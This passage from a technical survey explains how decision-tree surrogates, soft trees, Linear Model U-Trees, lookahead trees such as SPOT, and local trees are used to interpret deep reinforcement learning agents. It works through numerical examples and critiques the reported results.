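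INTERPRETER also uses a slightly different weight, the average Q-value minus the lowest one. With two actions, this is always half of VIPER's weight, so the resampling is identical. With three actions, the resampling can differ. If the Q-values are 10, 10 and 0, VIPER's weight is 10 and INTERPRETER's is 6.7. If they are 10, 0 and 0, VIPER's weight is still 10 but INTERPRETER's drops to 3.3, even though only one action is right in that state. The Pong result is therefore a fair test of INTERPRETER's own procedure but a weaker test of VIPER's original claim.

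*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about SYMPOL, a method that trains a tree directly, but it also compares VIPER with trees fitted in the style of DAgger. The table gives average returns over 25 test episodes, five for each of five training runs. Higher, or less negative, returns are better.

| Task | DAgger-style, depth 5 | VIPER, depth 5 | DAgger-style, depth 8 | VIPER, depth 8 | Network |
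|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (500 steps) | 446 | 457 | 476 | 480 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −97 | −77 | −75 | −75 | −72 |
| LunarLander | −197 | −200 | −150 | −169 | 241 |

VIPER is slightly ahead on CartPole and slightly behind on LunarLander, but there are too few runs for either difference to mean much. The results on five small grid-world tasks are just as close. Both methods fail badly on LunarLander, which suggests that limited depth and single-feature tests were a bigger problem there than the choice of states. These networks were trained with PPO as well.

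The perfect CartPole result from 2018 does not carry over to the longer version of the task. Marton and colleagues explain that the original version was easier because it ended after 200 steps. They cite a 2024 paper by Vos and Verwer in which VIPER averaged only 367 on the 500-step version.

More recent work has not settled whether Q-weighting helps. In their 2025 comparison, Kohler and colleagues got the best results on Atari games with Q-weighting, contrary to their earlier finding. But Atari games were a small part of the experiment, and the result is an average over linear formulas and small neural networks as well as trees. On the MuJoCo robots they used DAgger without Q-weighting, because VIPER's weights require a fixed list of actions. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) also concludes that VIPER's sampling brings no gain for small trees, but it reuses the VIPER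 scores from Marton and colleagues, so it isn't a separate replication.

Weighting remains common when several agents act together. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) fits a tree to each member of a team and gives more weight to states where an agent's action matters whatever its teammates do. In a game where two defenders guard two targets, this weighting did better than VIPER's original rule, particularly when both defenders used trees. Both rules weight the states, so the result doesn't show that weighting is better than not weighting. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) also keeps the resampling step, with weights based on the value to the whole team.

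The case for letting the tree act is therefore much stronger than for Q-weighting. Someone with a well-trained DQN loses little by trying both, and should compare trees with the same number of leaves.

### When the tree is too small to follow the agent

Neither method helps much if the agent's strategy doesn't fit into a small tree. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) compared VIPER with an optimiser that searches directly for the tree with the highest return. Each tree could use at most seven tests, and VIPER copied a perfect teacher. After up to two hours of computing, the optimiser's trees were at least as good as VIPER's on 11 of 13 tasks.

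The clearest case is a frozen lake of 12 by 12 squares, where the player has to reach a goal without falling into holes and sometimes slips sideways. On a scale from 0 for random play to 1 for the best possible play, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and the optimiser's scored 0.68. The teacher often crosses the right-hand part of the lake. VIPER's tree has leaves for that part, but a player following the tree never gets there and falls into holes on the left that those leaves could have been used to avoid.

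This can happen even though the tree chooses the training states. One reason is that D never shrinks, so the teacher's episodes from the first round stay in it. Another is that the labels and weights assume the teacher will choose all later actions. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then following the teacher, so an action can have a high value because of a route that only the teacher can complete.

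The leaves for the right-hand part are useful in a surrogate tree because they describe what the teacher does in places it often visits, which is what the reader wants to know. The optimiser's tree plays better, but it uses its own strategy, so it explains nothing about the teacher.

The same conflict affects the choice of training data. In the Pong experiment, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten episodes. The agent played only the first ten episodes, and trees played the other 790, so nearly all the training states came from trees. This suits a tree that will replace the agent. But a surrogate also has to match the agent in the states the agent visits, and these may be a small part of D as long as the trees play differently from the agent. A simple precaution is to keep adding episodes played by the agent, which DAgger allows through β, and to check the final tree on new episodes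 that the agent plays.

Some of the gap between VIPER and the optimiser comes from building the tree greedily rather than from copying. On a task built from the XOR function, where the right action depends on two features jointly, VIPER scored 0.34 and the optimiser 1.00. Greedy algorithms such as CART are known to struggle with XOR because neither feature looks useful as a first test. However, the optimiser needs a complete description of the environment, and on tic-tac-toe, the largest task, it was still well behind VIPER after two hours (0.43 against 0.80).

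### Soft decision trees

Another way round CART's greedy search is to make the tests gradual, so that all of them can be trained at once. In a soft decision tree, a state goes down both branches of every test, with a probability for each. Dahlin and colleagues give the probability of taking the right-hand branch at node i as

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)),

where x₁ to xₙ are the features, w₁ to wₙ and b are numbers learned separately for each node, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, usually 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This β has nothing to do with the one in DAgger. It controls how sharp the split is, and a very large β gives an ordinary oblique split.

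The rule of the invented cart-pole agent fits into one such node, with a weight of 10 on the angle, 1 on the angular velocity, and b = 0. At an angle of 1 and an angular velocity of −8, the sum is 2. The probability of taking the right-hand branch is then 0.88 with β = 1, 0.55 with β = 0.1, and almost exactly 1 with β = 10. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along the path to it, and each leaf holds a probability for every action.

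A small change in a weight changes these probabilities only slightly, so gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, can adjust the whole tree together. But the tree becomes harder to read. Marton and colleagues print two trees for cart-pole. The ordinary one begins by testing whether the pole's angular velocity is at most −0.8. The soft one begins with a weighted sum of all four features, and the reader then has to follow both branches.

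Dahlin and colleagues compared ordinary ("hard") and soft trees of depth 2 to 9, all fitted by plain copying. On the 200-step cart-pole task, hard trees of every depth except 3 earned the full return. Soft trees did so, within the margin of error, at depths 2 to 5 and 7. The smallest successful hard tree has three tests and needs 6 numbers, a feature and a threshold for each test. The smallest soft tree with an average return of 200 needs 52. The hard trees' agreement with the DQN was about the same at every depth, so greater depth didn't make them more faithful.

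The comparison is closer on mountain car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Hard trees of depth 7 or more matched or slightly beat the DQN, using at least 330 parameters. The best soft tree, at depth 5, came close to the DQN with 190 parameters, about 13% of the network's 1,419. Deeper soft trees agreed with the DQN less often, which the researchers attributed to overfitting, and above depth 7 they had more parameters than the network. On the car-racing task, no soft tree completed the track.

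Some researchers train a soft tree and then harden it, replacing each weighted sum with a test on one feature and each probability with a yes or no. When Marton and colleagues hardened soft trees trained directly on the task, the average return fell from 500 to 128 on the 500-step CartPole and from −310 to −1,343 on Pendulum, where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The hardened tree is easy to read, but it is a different policy from the soft one. If the soft tree was a copy of a network, researchers have to measure the hardened tree's agreement with that network again before presenting it as an explanation.

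## Fitting a tree to the network's Q-values

A tree fitted to the DQN's Q-values shows how much better one action is than another, including whether the alternatives would have been nearly as good or disastrous. In cart-pole, a leaf with Q-values of 100 for left and 99.8 for right covers states where the choice hardly matters, while a leaf with 100 for left and 9.6 for right covers critical states. A tree fitted to the agent's actions would have "left" in both leaves, so it wouldn't show this difference.

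The Q-values also show how good the agent's situation is. In a mountain-car tree from Liu and colleagues, one leaf covers states where the car has almost stopped on the left-hand slope. Its highest Q-value is −29.4, for pushing right. Another leaf covers states where the car is still climbing that slope at speed, and its highest Q-value is −25.2, for pushing left to gain more height. The agent loses one point per step, so the higher value means the goal is fewer steps away.

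### Linear Model U-Trees

Liu and colleagues call their 2018 method the Linear Model U-Tree, or LMUT. The continuous U-tree has a constant in each leaf, but LMUT has a linear formula there, so one leaf can cover states with different values. It grows a separate tree for each action a, and each leaf predicts

Q(s, a) ≈ w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ,

where x₁ to xₙ are the features of state s and the weights w₀ to wₙ belong to that leaf. The training procedure is:

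1. Start each tree as a single leaf.
2. Collect a batch of steps, recording the state, the action taken and the network's Q-value for that action.
3. Send each step to the tree for its action and follow the tests down to a leaf.
4. In each leaf, adjust the weights by gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between the formula and the network's Q-values.
5. If a leaf's formula improves too little, split the leaf. Choose the test that leaves the least variance in the network's Q-values within the two new groups.
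6. Give both new leaves a copy of the old weights and adjust them on their own data.
7. Repeat with the next batch.

Suppose a leaf for pushing left predicts 90 − 4 × angle. At an angle of 5 degrees it predicts 70, but the network's Q-value is 80. Gradient descent changes each weight by the step size times the error times the feature's value. With a step size of 0.01, the angle's weight rises by 0.01 × 10 × 5 = 0.5, to −3.5, and the constant rises by 0.1, to 90.1. The leaf now predicts 72.6.

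To choose an action, LMUT runs the state through each action's tree and takes the action with the highest prediction. Explaining a choice therefore means reading one leaf per action. If the leaf for pushing left has the formula 90 − 4 × angle and the leaf for pushing right has 88 + 3 × angle, the prediction for left exceeds the prediction for right by 2 − 7 × angle. In the states that both leaves cover, LMUT pushes left when the angle is below about 0.29 degrees, and each further degree to the right shifts the difference by 7 points in favour of pushing right.

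The network computes the Q-values of all actions at once, but LMUT uses only the value of the action taken, which may waste useful information. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained other neural networks to copy agents, and networks trained on all the actions' values at every update performed much better than those trained on one value at a time.

### Recorded training and live play

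Liu and colleagues tried two sources of data. In "experience training", they saved every state and action from the DQN's own training and labelled them afterwards with the finished network's Q-values. In "active play", the finished network played and the tree learned from each batch as it arrived, while the share of random actions fell from 100% to zero.

Experience training needs a large archive of recorded steps, which someone who receives only the finished network won't have. The archive also contains many states from the early period when the DQN played badly. But experience training has the advantage of working with algorithms that need all the data at once. Liu and colleagues used two of these, CART and M5. M5 is an older algorithm that can put either constants or linear formulas in the leaves. They had 150,000 recorded steps for mountain car and 70,000 for cart-pole, compared with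 30,000 steps of active play for each task.

### Value error and return

The value error is the average difference between the tree's Q-values and the network's. The table compares it with the return each tree earned when it chose the actions itself.

| Method | Mountain car: value error | Leaves | Return | Cart-pole: value error | Leaves | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 0.284 | 1,772 | −157.19 | 15.97 | 55,531 | 100.52 |
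| M5, constants | 0.265 | 780 | −200.00 | 25.74 | 615 | 65.59 |
| M5, linear formulas | 0.183 | 240 | −178.72 | 19.06 | 155 | 49.99 |
| LMUT, experience training | 0.467 | 621 | −154.57 | 13.83 | 658 | 145.80 |
| LMUT, active play | 0.475 | 453 | −149.91 | 14.23 | 416 | 147.91 |
| DQN | – | – | −126.43 | – | – | 175.52 |

On mountain car, M5 with linear formulas had the lowest value error, but its return was 24 points worse than LMUT's. M5 with constants also had a much lower error than LMUT, yet it never reached the goal within the 200-step limit. On cart-pole, LMUT had the lowest error and the highest return of the trees. Its return was still about 30 points below the DQN's, and its tree had 658 leaves, too many to read as a whole.

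Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the training data. Early in training, the DQN took many poor actions. CART and M5 fit all parts of the archive equally well, while LMUT processes it in order and ends up more closely fitting the most recent steps, which come from when the DQN was already playing well. They also saw CART and M5 choose poor actions in important situations, such as when the pole was tilting at high speed.

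This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The finished network supplied all the labels, so the early data didn't give the trees wrong values to fit. It could only make them use up leaves on states and actions that the finished agent avoids. Active play removes that data, but it raised LMUT's return by only 5 points on mountain car and 2 on cart-pole (with fewer steps and fewer leaves). Fitting M5 to the finished agent's play would have been a more direct test, but Liu and colleagues didn't do this and left sampling to future work.

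Another likely cause is that small errors in Q-values can change the action. If every value in the tree is within e of the network's, the tree is certain to choose the same action only where the network's best action leads by more than 2e. The M5 tree with linear formulas scored 52 points less than the DQN over about 179 steps, or 0.29 per step ignoring discounting. If two Q-values are each off by 0.183 in opposite directions, the tree can prefer an action that is up to 0.37 worse. Errors of that size could therefore account for the whole loss.

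*Policy Distillation* (2015) reports the same problem in neural networks trained to copy DQNs on Atari games. Networks that minimised the squared error in Q-values played worse than networks that copied the DQN's preferences among actions. The best action's Q-value is often only slightly higher than the others, and squared error gives such small differences little weight. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that confusing two nearly equal actions does little harm. But the harm adds up if the tree makes such mistakes at most steps.

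### Fitting the differences between actions

Trees have an additional difficulty, because the tests that best predict Q-values may be useless for choosing actions. Take four invented cart-pole states:

| Cart | Pole leans | Q-value of left | Q-value of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | left | 100 | 99 |
| Centre | right | 99 | 100 |
| Near the edge | left | 20 | 19 |
| Near the edge | right | 19 | 20 |

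The Q-values of "left" have a variance of 1,600.25. A test on the cart's position leaves a variance of 0.25 in each group, while a test on the pole's lean leaves 1,600, so a tree with one test uses the position. It predicts 99.5 for both actions at the centre and 19.5 for both near the edge. Its value error is only 0.5, but it can't choose between left and right. A one-test tree fitted to the actions would use the lean and choose the correct action in all four states.

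*Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) compared small trees fitted to Q-values with ones fitted to actions. On the 200-step cart-pole task, trees with up to 63 nodes averaged a return of 26 when fitted to Q-values and 191 when fitted to actions. On mountain car and Acrobot, the Q-value trees got the worst possible score at every tree size. But in a commercial fighting game and a driving simulator, they scored within 5% of the trees fitted to actions.

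One remedy is to fit the tree to advantages instead of Q-values. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). If V(s) is the highest Q-value in the state, the advantages of "left" in the four states are 0, −1, 0 and −1. The position no longer explains any of the variance, and a test on the lean removes all of it. The reader can still see how much worse the other action is, but not how good the state is.

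Li and colleagues used advantages to measure how much each action loses, so each leaf takes the action with the smallest total loss over its states. For small trees, they had to add a penalty for disagreeing with the agent. On Pong, with tree size limited to 80, their tree played about as well as VIPER's. It is a better candidate for a surrogate tree, because the states it visited were much closer to the agent's own, with a distance score of 0.087 against 0.345 for VIPER's.

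In 2021, some of LMUT's creators also switched from Q-values to advantages. In *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues first trained a network to describe the screen by a few features of each object, then fitted a tree to predict advantages from those features. Their algorithm tries out sequences of splits instead of choosing each one greedily, and it penalises large trees. In Flappy Bird, where a bird has to fly between pipes, their tree with 62 leaves explained as much of the variance in advantages as a CART tree with 1,007 leaves fitted to pixels. CART needed only 204 leaves when it used the object features, so much of the reduction came from the features rather than the search. These results measure how accurately the trees predict advantages, not the return.

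### The feature-influence formula

Liu and colleagues also used LMUT to rank the features. They calculate the influence of a test on feature f as

(1 + w_f² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)) × (variance before the split − average variance after it),

where the variance is that of the Q-values, the average is weighted by group size, and the weights w come from the node's linear formula. A feature's total influence is the sum over all tests on it.

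For example, suppose a node contains 100 states whose Q-values have a variance of 400. A test on the pole's angle splits them into 60 states with a variance of 100 and 40 with a variance of 150. The average variance after the split is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 150 = 120, so the test reduces the variance by 280. If the angle has a weight of 3 and the other three features have weights of 1, the angle's share of the squared weights is 9/12 = 0.75. The influence of the test is (1 + 0.75) × 280 = 490.

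For mountain car, Liu and colleagues report a total influence of 377 for velocity and 171 for position. For cart-pole, the totals are 30,542 for the pole's angle, 8,088 for the cart's velocity, 7,172 for the cart's position and 2,954 for the pole's angular velocity.

They note that the top feature in each task "matches the common understanding of the domains". This checks the ranking against common sense about the task, not against the network. If the agent relied on something unexpected, the check would not reveal that a sensible-looking ranking was wrong. The lower ranks are less obviously sensible. The pole's angular velocity comes last, although the four-leaf tree of Vos and Verwer balances the pole using only the pole's angle and angular velocity. The DQN may have made little use of angular velocity, but only an intervention could show that.

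The formula has two weaknesses. First, the weights depend on units. If the weights in the example are per radian, switching the angle to degrees makes its weight 57 times smaller and reduces the influence from 490 to about 280, although the tree's predictions stay the same. Second, the formula measures what changes the Q-values, which may not be what changes the action. In the four invented states, the lean alone decides the action, but the tests on it remove a variance of only 0.25 each, compared with 1,600 for the earlier test on the cart's position.

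In a Flappy Bird example from 2021, Liu and colleagues set the feature for the vertical distance between bird and pipe to zero, generated the corresponding image and ran the DQN on it. The tree's predicted advantage for moving down fell from 0.23 to 0.11. This comes closer to testing what drives the agent, but it is a single example, and the generated image may differ from the original in more than the distance.

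### Pruning and the agent's robustness to noise

Trees tend to grow as large as their limits allow. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), cart-pole trees limited to 1,024 leaves grew far larger than the task requires. Pruning removes or prevents unnecessary leaves. *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning* (Green and Sheppard, 2024) tested two forms of pruning on LMUTs trained by active play. Prepruning does not split a leaf whose error is already below a threshold. Postpruning collects 30,000 new steps after training and removes a group of leaves if the node above them predicts the new Q-values better. Green and Sheppard also changed step 6 of the training procedure so that new leaves start with small random weights, because new leaves that copied the old weights performed very poorly.

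Green and Sheppard also asked whether some DQNs are easier to copy with a tree. For each of three tasks, they trained two DQNs to the same target return, then added random noise to the Q-values until the return fell. They call the DQN that tolerates more noise more robust. A tree's errors act much like noise, so neither should often change the chosen action when the best action's Q-value is far above the others.

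The table shows the results without prepruning. Each arrow goes from the unpruned tree's result to the postpruned tree's. The value error is a median.

| Task and DQN | Leaves | Value error | Tree's return | DQN's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, less robust | 121 → 64 | 3.30 → 1.20 | 19 → 17 | 500 |
| Cart-pole, more robust | 117 → 85 | 1.60 → 1.42 | 54 → 62 | 500 |
| Mountain car, less robust | 196 → 153 | 140 → 131 | −200 → −200 | −147 |
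| Mountain car, more robust | 195 → 160 | 497 → 480 | −155 → −156 | −141 |
| Acrobot, less robust | 89 → 80 | 25.6 → 25.9 | −306 → −330 | −78 |
| Acrobot, more robust | 90 → 73 | 21.2 → 20.7 | −352 → −247 | −75 |

Postpruning made the trees smaller and kept their Q-values at least as accurate, but its effect on return was mixed. Prepruning made little consistent difference. Green and Sheppard recommend skipping prepruning and comparing the postpruned tree with the original on new data.

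On cart-pole and mountain car, trees copied from the less robust DQN did no better than random play, which scores 21 on cart-pole and −200 on mountain car. Trees copied from the more robust DQN did clearly better. Acrobot results were mixed. Each task had only one pair of DQNs, so some other difference between the two networks could be responsible. Longer training alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the more robust cart-pole DQN had trained for fewer episodes. Even the best cart-pole tree, which used both kinds of pruning, scored only 75 out of a possible 500.

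In mountain car, true Q-values lie between −100 and 0, because the reward is −1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99. The median errors of 140 and 497 are larger than that whole range. Both DQNs kept their return under noise of roughly 75 points or more in either direction, which suggests that their own Q-values were badly scaled. A DQN can still choose good actions with badly scaled Q-values, but a reader can't then interpret the numbers in the tree's leaves as future reward.

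Green and Sheppard suggest training the DQN further on the states the tree reaches. This might bring the DQN and the tree closer together, but the tree would then explain a different agent from the original.

### Model trees for robots

Agents that control robots usually output continuous forces and angles, so the linear formulas in the leaves predict actions rather than Q-values, as they do in ORCAID. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2022) fits such a tree to a PPO agent that docks a simulated ship. The agent receives nine features, such as the distance to the berth, and sets three thruster forces and two thruster angles.

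They started with randomly chosen states and added states from episodes in which the tree crashed the ship. The final tree has 681 leaves. Over 1,000 episodes, its average error was between 7.6% and 9.3% of each output's range, and it crashed about 3% more often than the agent. The tree's behavior differed most from the agent's in episodes where the agent itself crashed, so it is least reliable for explaining the failures people would most want to understand.

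One tree covers all five outputs, with five formulas in each leaf. *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (2022) cites simplicity and building time as the reasons for using one tree instead of five. The reader also has only one path to follow, instead of one per action as in LMUT.

The agent steers the ship while the tree runs alongside it to provide explanations. For each output, a feature's contribution is its weight times its value, divided by the sum of the absolute values of these products for all features. If two features have weights of 2 and −1 and values of 3 and 2, the products are 6 and −2, and the contributions are 75% and −25%. Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation ignores the tests on the path to the leaf, and that contributions change abruptly when the ship moves from one leaf to another. Also, a feature whose value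 is zero has a contribution of zero, however large its weight.

Near the berth, the tree gave most importance to the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. Gjærum and colleagues considered this correct because those features were changing while the distances to the berth hardly changed. But a feature can change without affecting the agent, so this doesn't show that the agent was using it. A master's thesis, *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees*, compared its tree's feature contributions with those from SHAP, which estimates each feature's contribution from the agent's own outputs on altered inputs. This is a somewhat stronger comparison, and the two sets of contributions looked similar.

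Some agents with continuous actions have a second network, called a critic, that estimates Q-values. In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) use the critic to decide where a surrogate needs more detail. Their surrogate stores a set of reference states, each with a linear formula for the action, and applies the formula of the one nearest the current state. It has no tests, unlike a tree. The method adds reference states where the critic gives the surrogate's action a low value.

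On LunarLander, this method used 56 formulas to reach a return of 155, while placing the new reference states at random used 152 formulas to reach 161. The agent's own return was 162. On a two-legged walking robot, the method reached 226 with 117 formulas, and random placement reached 195 with 364. Both were below the agent's 313. The critic therefore helps to keep the surrogate small. However, a low Q-value can also mean that the state is bad whatever the agent does. The advantage would distinguish a bad state from a bad action, because it measures how much worse the surrogate's action is than the agent's.

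## Explaining single decisions with lookahead trees, local trees and rules

The trees described so far summarise an agent's whole policy. Someone watching the agent often has a narrower question, such as why it just pushed the cart left. Many methods that answer such questions also use trees, but the word has two meanings. A tree of tests, the kind CART grows, shows how the action depends on the state. In a lookahead tree, each node is a state and each branch is an action that leads to the next state.

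### SPOT: sampling the agent's possible futures

Gozlan and Goldman (2026), in *SPOTting the Future*, present SPOT (Sampling Policy Observation Tree), which builds a lookahead tree from an agent and a simulator of its environment:

1. Put the current state at the top of the tree.
2. Draw N actions at random, using the probabilities that the agent's policy gives them in this state.
3. Count how often each action came up.
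4. For each action that came up at least once, simulate one step. Attach the resulting state as a new node and write the count on the branch.
5. Do the same at every new node until the tree is K steps deep.

Some agents, such as those trained with PPO, supply the probabilities directly. A DQN supplies only Q-values, so SPOT converts them with a function called softmax:

p(a) = exp(Q(s, a)) / (sum of exp(Q(s, b)) over all actions b).

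With two actions, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the Q-values. A difference of 1 gives 0.73 and 0.27, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and 0.12, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95 and 0.05.

Here is a two-step lookahead for cart-pole with invented Q-values. In the current state, the Q-values are 91.1 for left and 90.1 for right, so SPOT draws left about 73 times in 100. After a push to the left, they are 89 for left and 91 for right, and after a push to the right, they are 90 for left and 87 for right. The total in the table is the reward from the two pushes, 1 + 0.99, plus 0.99² times the highest Q-value in the state they lead to.

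| Pushes | Probability | Highest Q-value afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, right | 0.73 × 0.88 = 0.64 | 90.9 | 91.1 |
| left, left | 0.73 × 0.12 = 0.09 | 88.9 | 89.1 |
| right, left | 0.27 × 0.95 = 0.26 | 89.9 | 90.1 |
| right, right | 0.27 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 86.9 | 87.2 |

The most likely path is left, then right. The main alternative, right then left, is only one point worse because the second push largely undoes the first. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), which shows people the outcomes of the chosen action and an alternative side by side, warns that changing a single action often makes a negligible or easily reversible difference.

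The softmax step is a weak point for DQNs. A DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the agent in the example would push left every time, and the branch for pushing right, with its count of about 27, describes an action the agent never takes. The probabilities also depend on the units of the reward. If every reward were ten times as large, the difference in the first state would be 10 instead of 1 and SPOT would almost never draw right, although the agent would behave the same way.

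Gozlan and Goldman prove that the most frequently drawn action is the agent's preferred one if N is large enough, but N has to be very large when the Q-values are close. With Q-values of 100 and 99.8, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, and in 100 draws the wrong action comes out ahead about one time in six. As the probabilities of k actions become equal, the chance that a wrong action comes out ahead approaches (k − 1)/k, or 75% for four actions. Someone with a DQN can avoid this by following the highest Q-value at each step and adding the alternatives of interest by hand.

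### The traffic-light case study

Gozlan and Goldman tested SPOT on a PPO agent that recommends one of four traffic-light settings at a simulated crossroads every five seconds. A human operator decides whether to follow the recommendation. SPOT drew 100 actions at each node and looked three steps (15 seconds) ahead. The software then compared how rewards, value estimates and queues developed along the most frequently drawn path and along the path that starts with the second most frequent action. It advised the operator to trust the agent, watch it or intervene.

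Ten minutes into an episode, the researchers blocked a lane with a stationary vehicle for ten minutes. The queue formed beyond the reach of the sensors, so the agent's input looked normal. Ten seconds after the blockage began, the agent strongly favoured keeping the current setting, but SPOT advised the operator to intervene and identified a setting with a shorter expected wait. About four minutes later, it advised trusting the agent. A SHAP chart for the earlier decision showed which features influenced the agent, but not the consequences of the decision.

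This example is only an illustration. Gozlan and Goldman don't report how often the advice was right or how much waiting time it would save, and they leave user studies to future work. They also don't compare the decision with one made at the same moment in an episode without the blockage, so the advice may have had another cause. The tree could reflect the blockage only because the simulator contained the stationary vehicle. At a real crossroads, somebody would have to add the vehicle to the simulator first.

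Advice to intervene also doesn't explain why the agent acted as it did. Suppose the highest Q-value after pushing left and then right in the cart-pole example were 60 instead of 90.9. The total for that path would drop to 60.8, and pushing right first would look much better. The agent would still push left, because its Q-values in the current state would be the same. The tree would then be evidence that the agent is making a mistake, without showing why it makes it.

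### Why a lookahead tree doesn't show that the agent looked ahead

The simulator produces the future states in a lookahead tree, and the agent only chooses an action in each. The invented cart-pole agent that pushes left when 10 × angle + angular velocity is below zero has no representation of the future. Its lookahead tree would still show a sensible sequence of pushes that keeps the pole up, which a reader could easily mistake for the agent's plan. Some networks plan internally, but showing this requires evidence from inside the network.

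Q-values estimate future reward, but they don't show which future the agent expects either. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that this future can't in general be recovered from Q-values. In their example, two different routes both end with a reward of 2. The starting state is worth 2 whichever route the agent expects to take, so the route can't be inferred from that value.

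They solve this by recording the expected future during training. Each time Q-learning updates a Q-value, a second table receives the same kind of update, but it accumulates expected visits to states instead of expected reward. If both tables start at zero, multiplying the expected visits by the rewards gives exactly the Q-values. For a DQN, a second network replaces the table, and this equality is no longer guaranteed.

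These records can differ from a simulation. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past games, and its record overestimated the chance of going bust after taking a card. This overestimate explains why the agent stopped drawing cards too early, which a simulation of the real game could not explain. However, the method can't be used on a network that has already been trained, because the record has to be made during training.

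### Local surrogate trees

A local surrogate tree is a tree of tests fitted only to states near the one being explained. For example, the invented cart-pole agent pushes left at an angle of 4 degrees and an angular velocity of −60 degrees per second. To explain this push, we draw a few hundred states with angles close to 4 and angular velocities between −80 and −20, label them with the agent's actions, and fit a tree with one test. The test will be close to "angular velocity ≤ −40", because at 4 degrees the agent's sum changes sign at −40. The explanation is that the agent pushes left because the pole is swinging left faster than 40 degrees per second.

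This is correct near the original state but wrong elsewhere. At an angle of 1 and an angular velocity of −20, the agent pushes left, but the local tree predicts a push to the right. The local tree also omits the angle, which helps drive the action, because the angle hardly varied in the sample. With a wider sample, the tree would include the angle, but it would need more tests or agree less with the agent.

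LIME, a general method for explaining single outputs, works in the same way but usually fits a linear formula instead of a tree. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) applies LIME to agents by treating the choice of action as a classification task. *LIMEtree* (2020) replaces the formula with a tree that covers several possible outputs at once. *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (2018) uses a tree to explain why a model didn't give an alternative output. It trains the tree to separate the alternative from all other outputs, finds the nearest leaf that gives the alternative, and reports the tests that lead there but not to the current leaf. The foil trees closely matched the models they explained on three standard classification tasks, but that doesn't show how well they would work for agents.

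Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) build a lookahead tree in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, though they call it a local surrogate tree. They start many simulations from the current state and group them at each step by the action the agent chooses. To keep the tree narrow, they can merge a rare action into the group whose action loses the least Q-value. Unlike SPOT, which draws the agent's actions at random, this method gets its branches from randomness in the environment. This suits a DQN better, because before merging, every branch is something the agent would do.

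They tested the trees on a simulated epidemic, in which the agent chooses five cities, one after another, to start vaccinating. The agent, a DQN variant, scored −149.8 on average. With its choices restricted to the actions in the tree, it scored −152.2, compared with −184.2 for a LIME model. This shows that the trees left out few important actions, but not that they could replace the network, which still chose among the branches. In a grid world, the restriction did not lower the return when every move succeeded, but lowered it by 4.4% when one move in ten went in a random direction.

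Mern and colleagues also displayed the average state at each node of an epidemic tree. They concluded that the agent starts with cities where many people are still susceptible rather than those with the most infections. This describes when the agent chooses a city, but the numbers of susceptible and infected people are related, so one would have to intervene on them to find out which drives the choice.

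### TripleTree: action, value and change over time

A tree of tests can also contain information about the future. *TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2021) grows a tree whose leaves group states that are similar in the agent's action, the state's value, and how the features change in the next step. It calculates the value from the rewards recorded after each state, so it needs only recordings of the agent, not its Q-values.

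The score of a test is

θ₁ × (action impurity removed) + θ₂ × (value variance removed) + θ₃ × (variance of change removed),

where each amount is a share of the impurity or variance at the top of the tree, and the weights θ are the user's choice. Suppose one test at the top removes 30% of the action impurity, 60% of the value variance and none of the variance of change. Another removes 45%, 15% and 15%. With equal weights of 1/3, the first test wins by 0.30 to 0.25. With all the weight on the action, the second wins.

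Each leaf also records which leaf the agent tends to enter next and how long it usually takes to get there. An algorithm can chain these records into the most likely route between two leaves, without a simulator. But the probability of each move depends only on the current leaf, not on how the agent reached it, so a chain may join parts of different episodes into a route the agent would never take.

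Bewley and Lawry first tested the method on a car that can accelerate in either direction along a road with a wall at each end. They used four versions of the reward and trees with up to 200 leaves. Trees that gave equal weight to actions, values and changes predicted actions and changes almost as accurately as trees built to predict only one of these, but they predicted values noticeably less well. One tree gives explanations such as "the car would accelerate left if its speed were at least 0.045". Such explanations are derived from the nearest leaf with the other action, and nobody ran the agent at that speed to confirm this one.

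For LunarLander, the tree had 450 leaves and was fitted to 100,000 recorded steps. Its errors stayed well above zero, particularly for changes in the state, but it showed a flaw that was not apparent from the agent's high return. When the agent approaches from the right, it takes a less direct path than from the left and sometimes misses the landing zone, then has to shuffle along the ground to reach it.

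### Distal explanations: adding a causal model

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* combines a surrogate tree with a hand-drawn graph and a small neural network. The graph shows how actions and features affect each other and the reward. The network predicts the "distal" action, the later action that the current one makes possible. The idea came from 240 explanations that people wrote about agents playing scenarios in the strategy game StarCraft II. These explanations often mentioned future actions.

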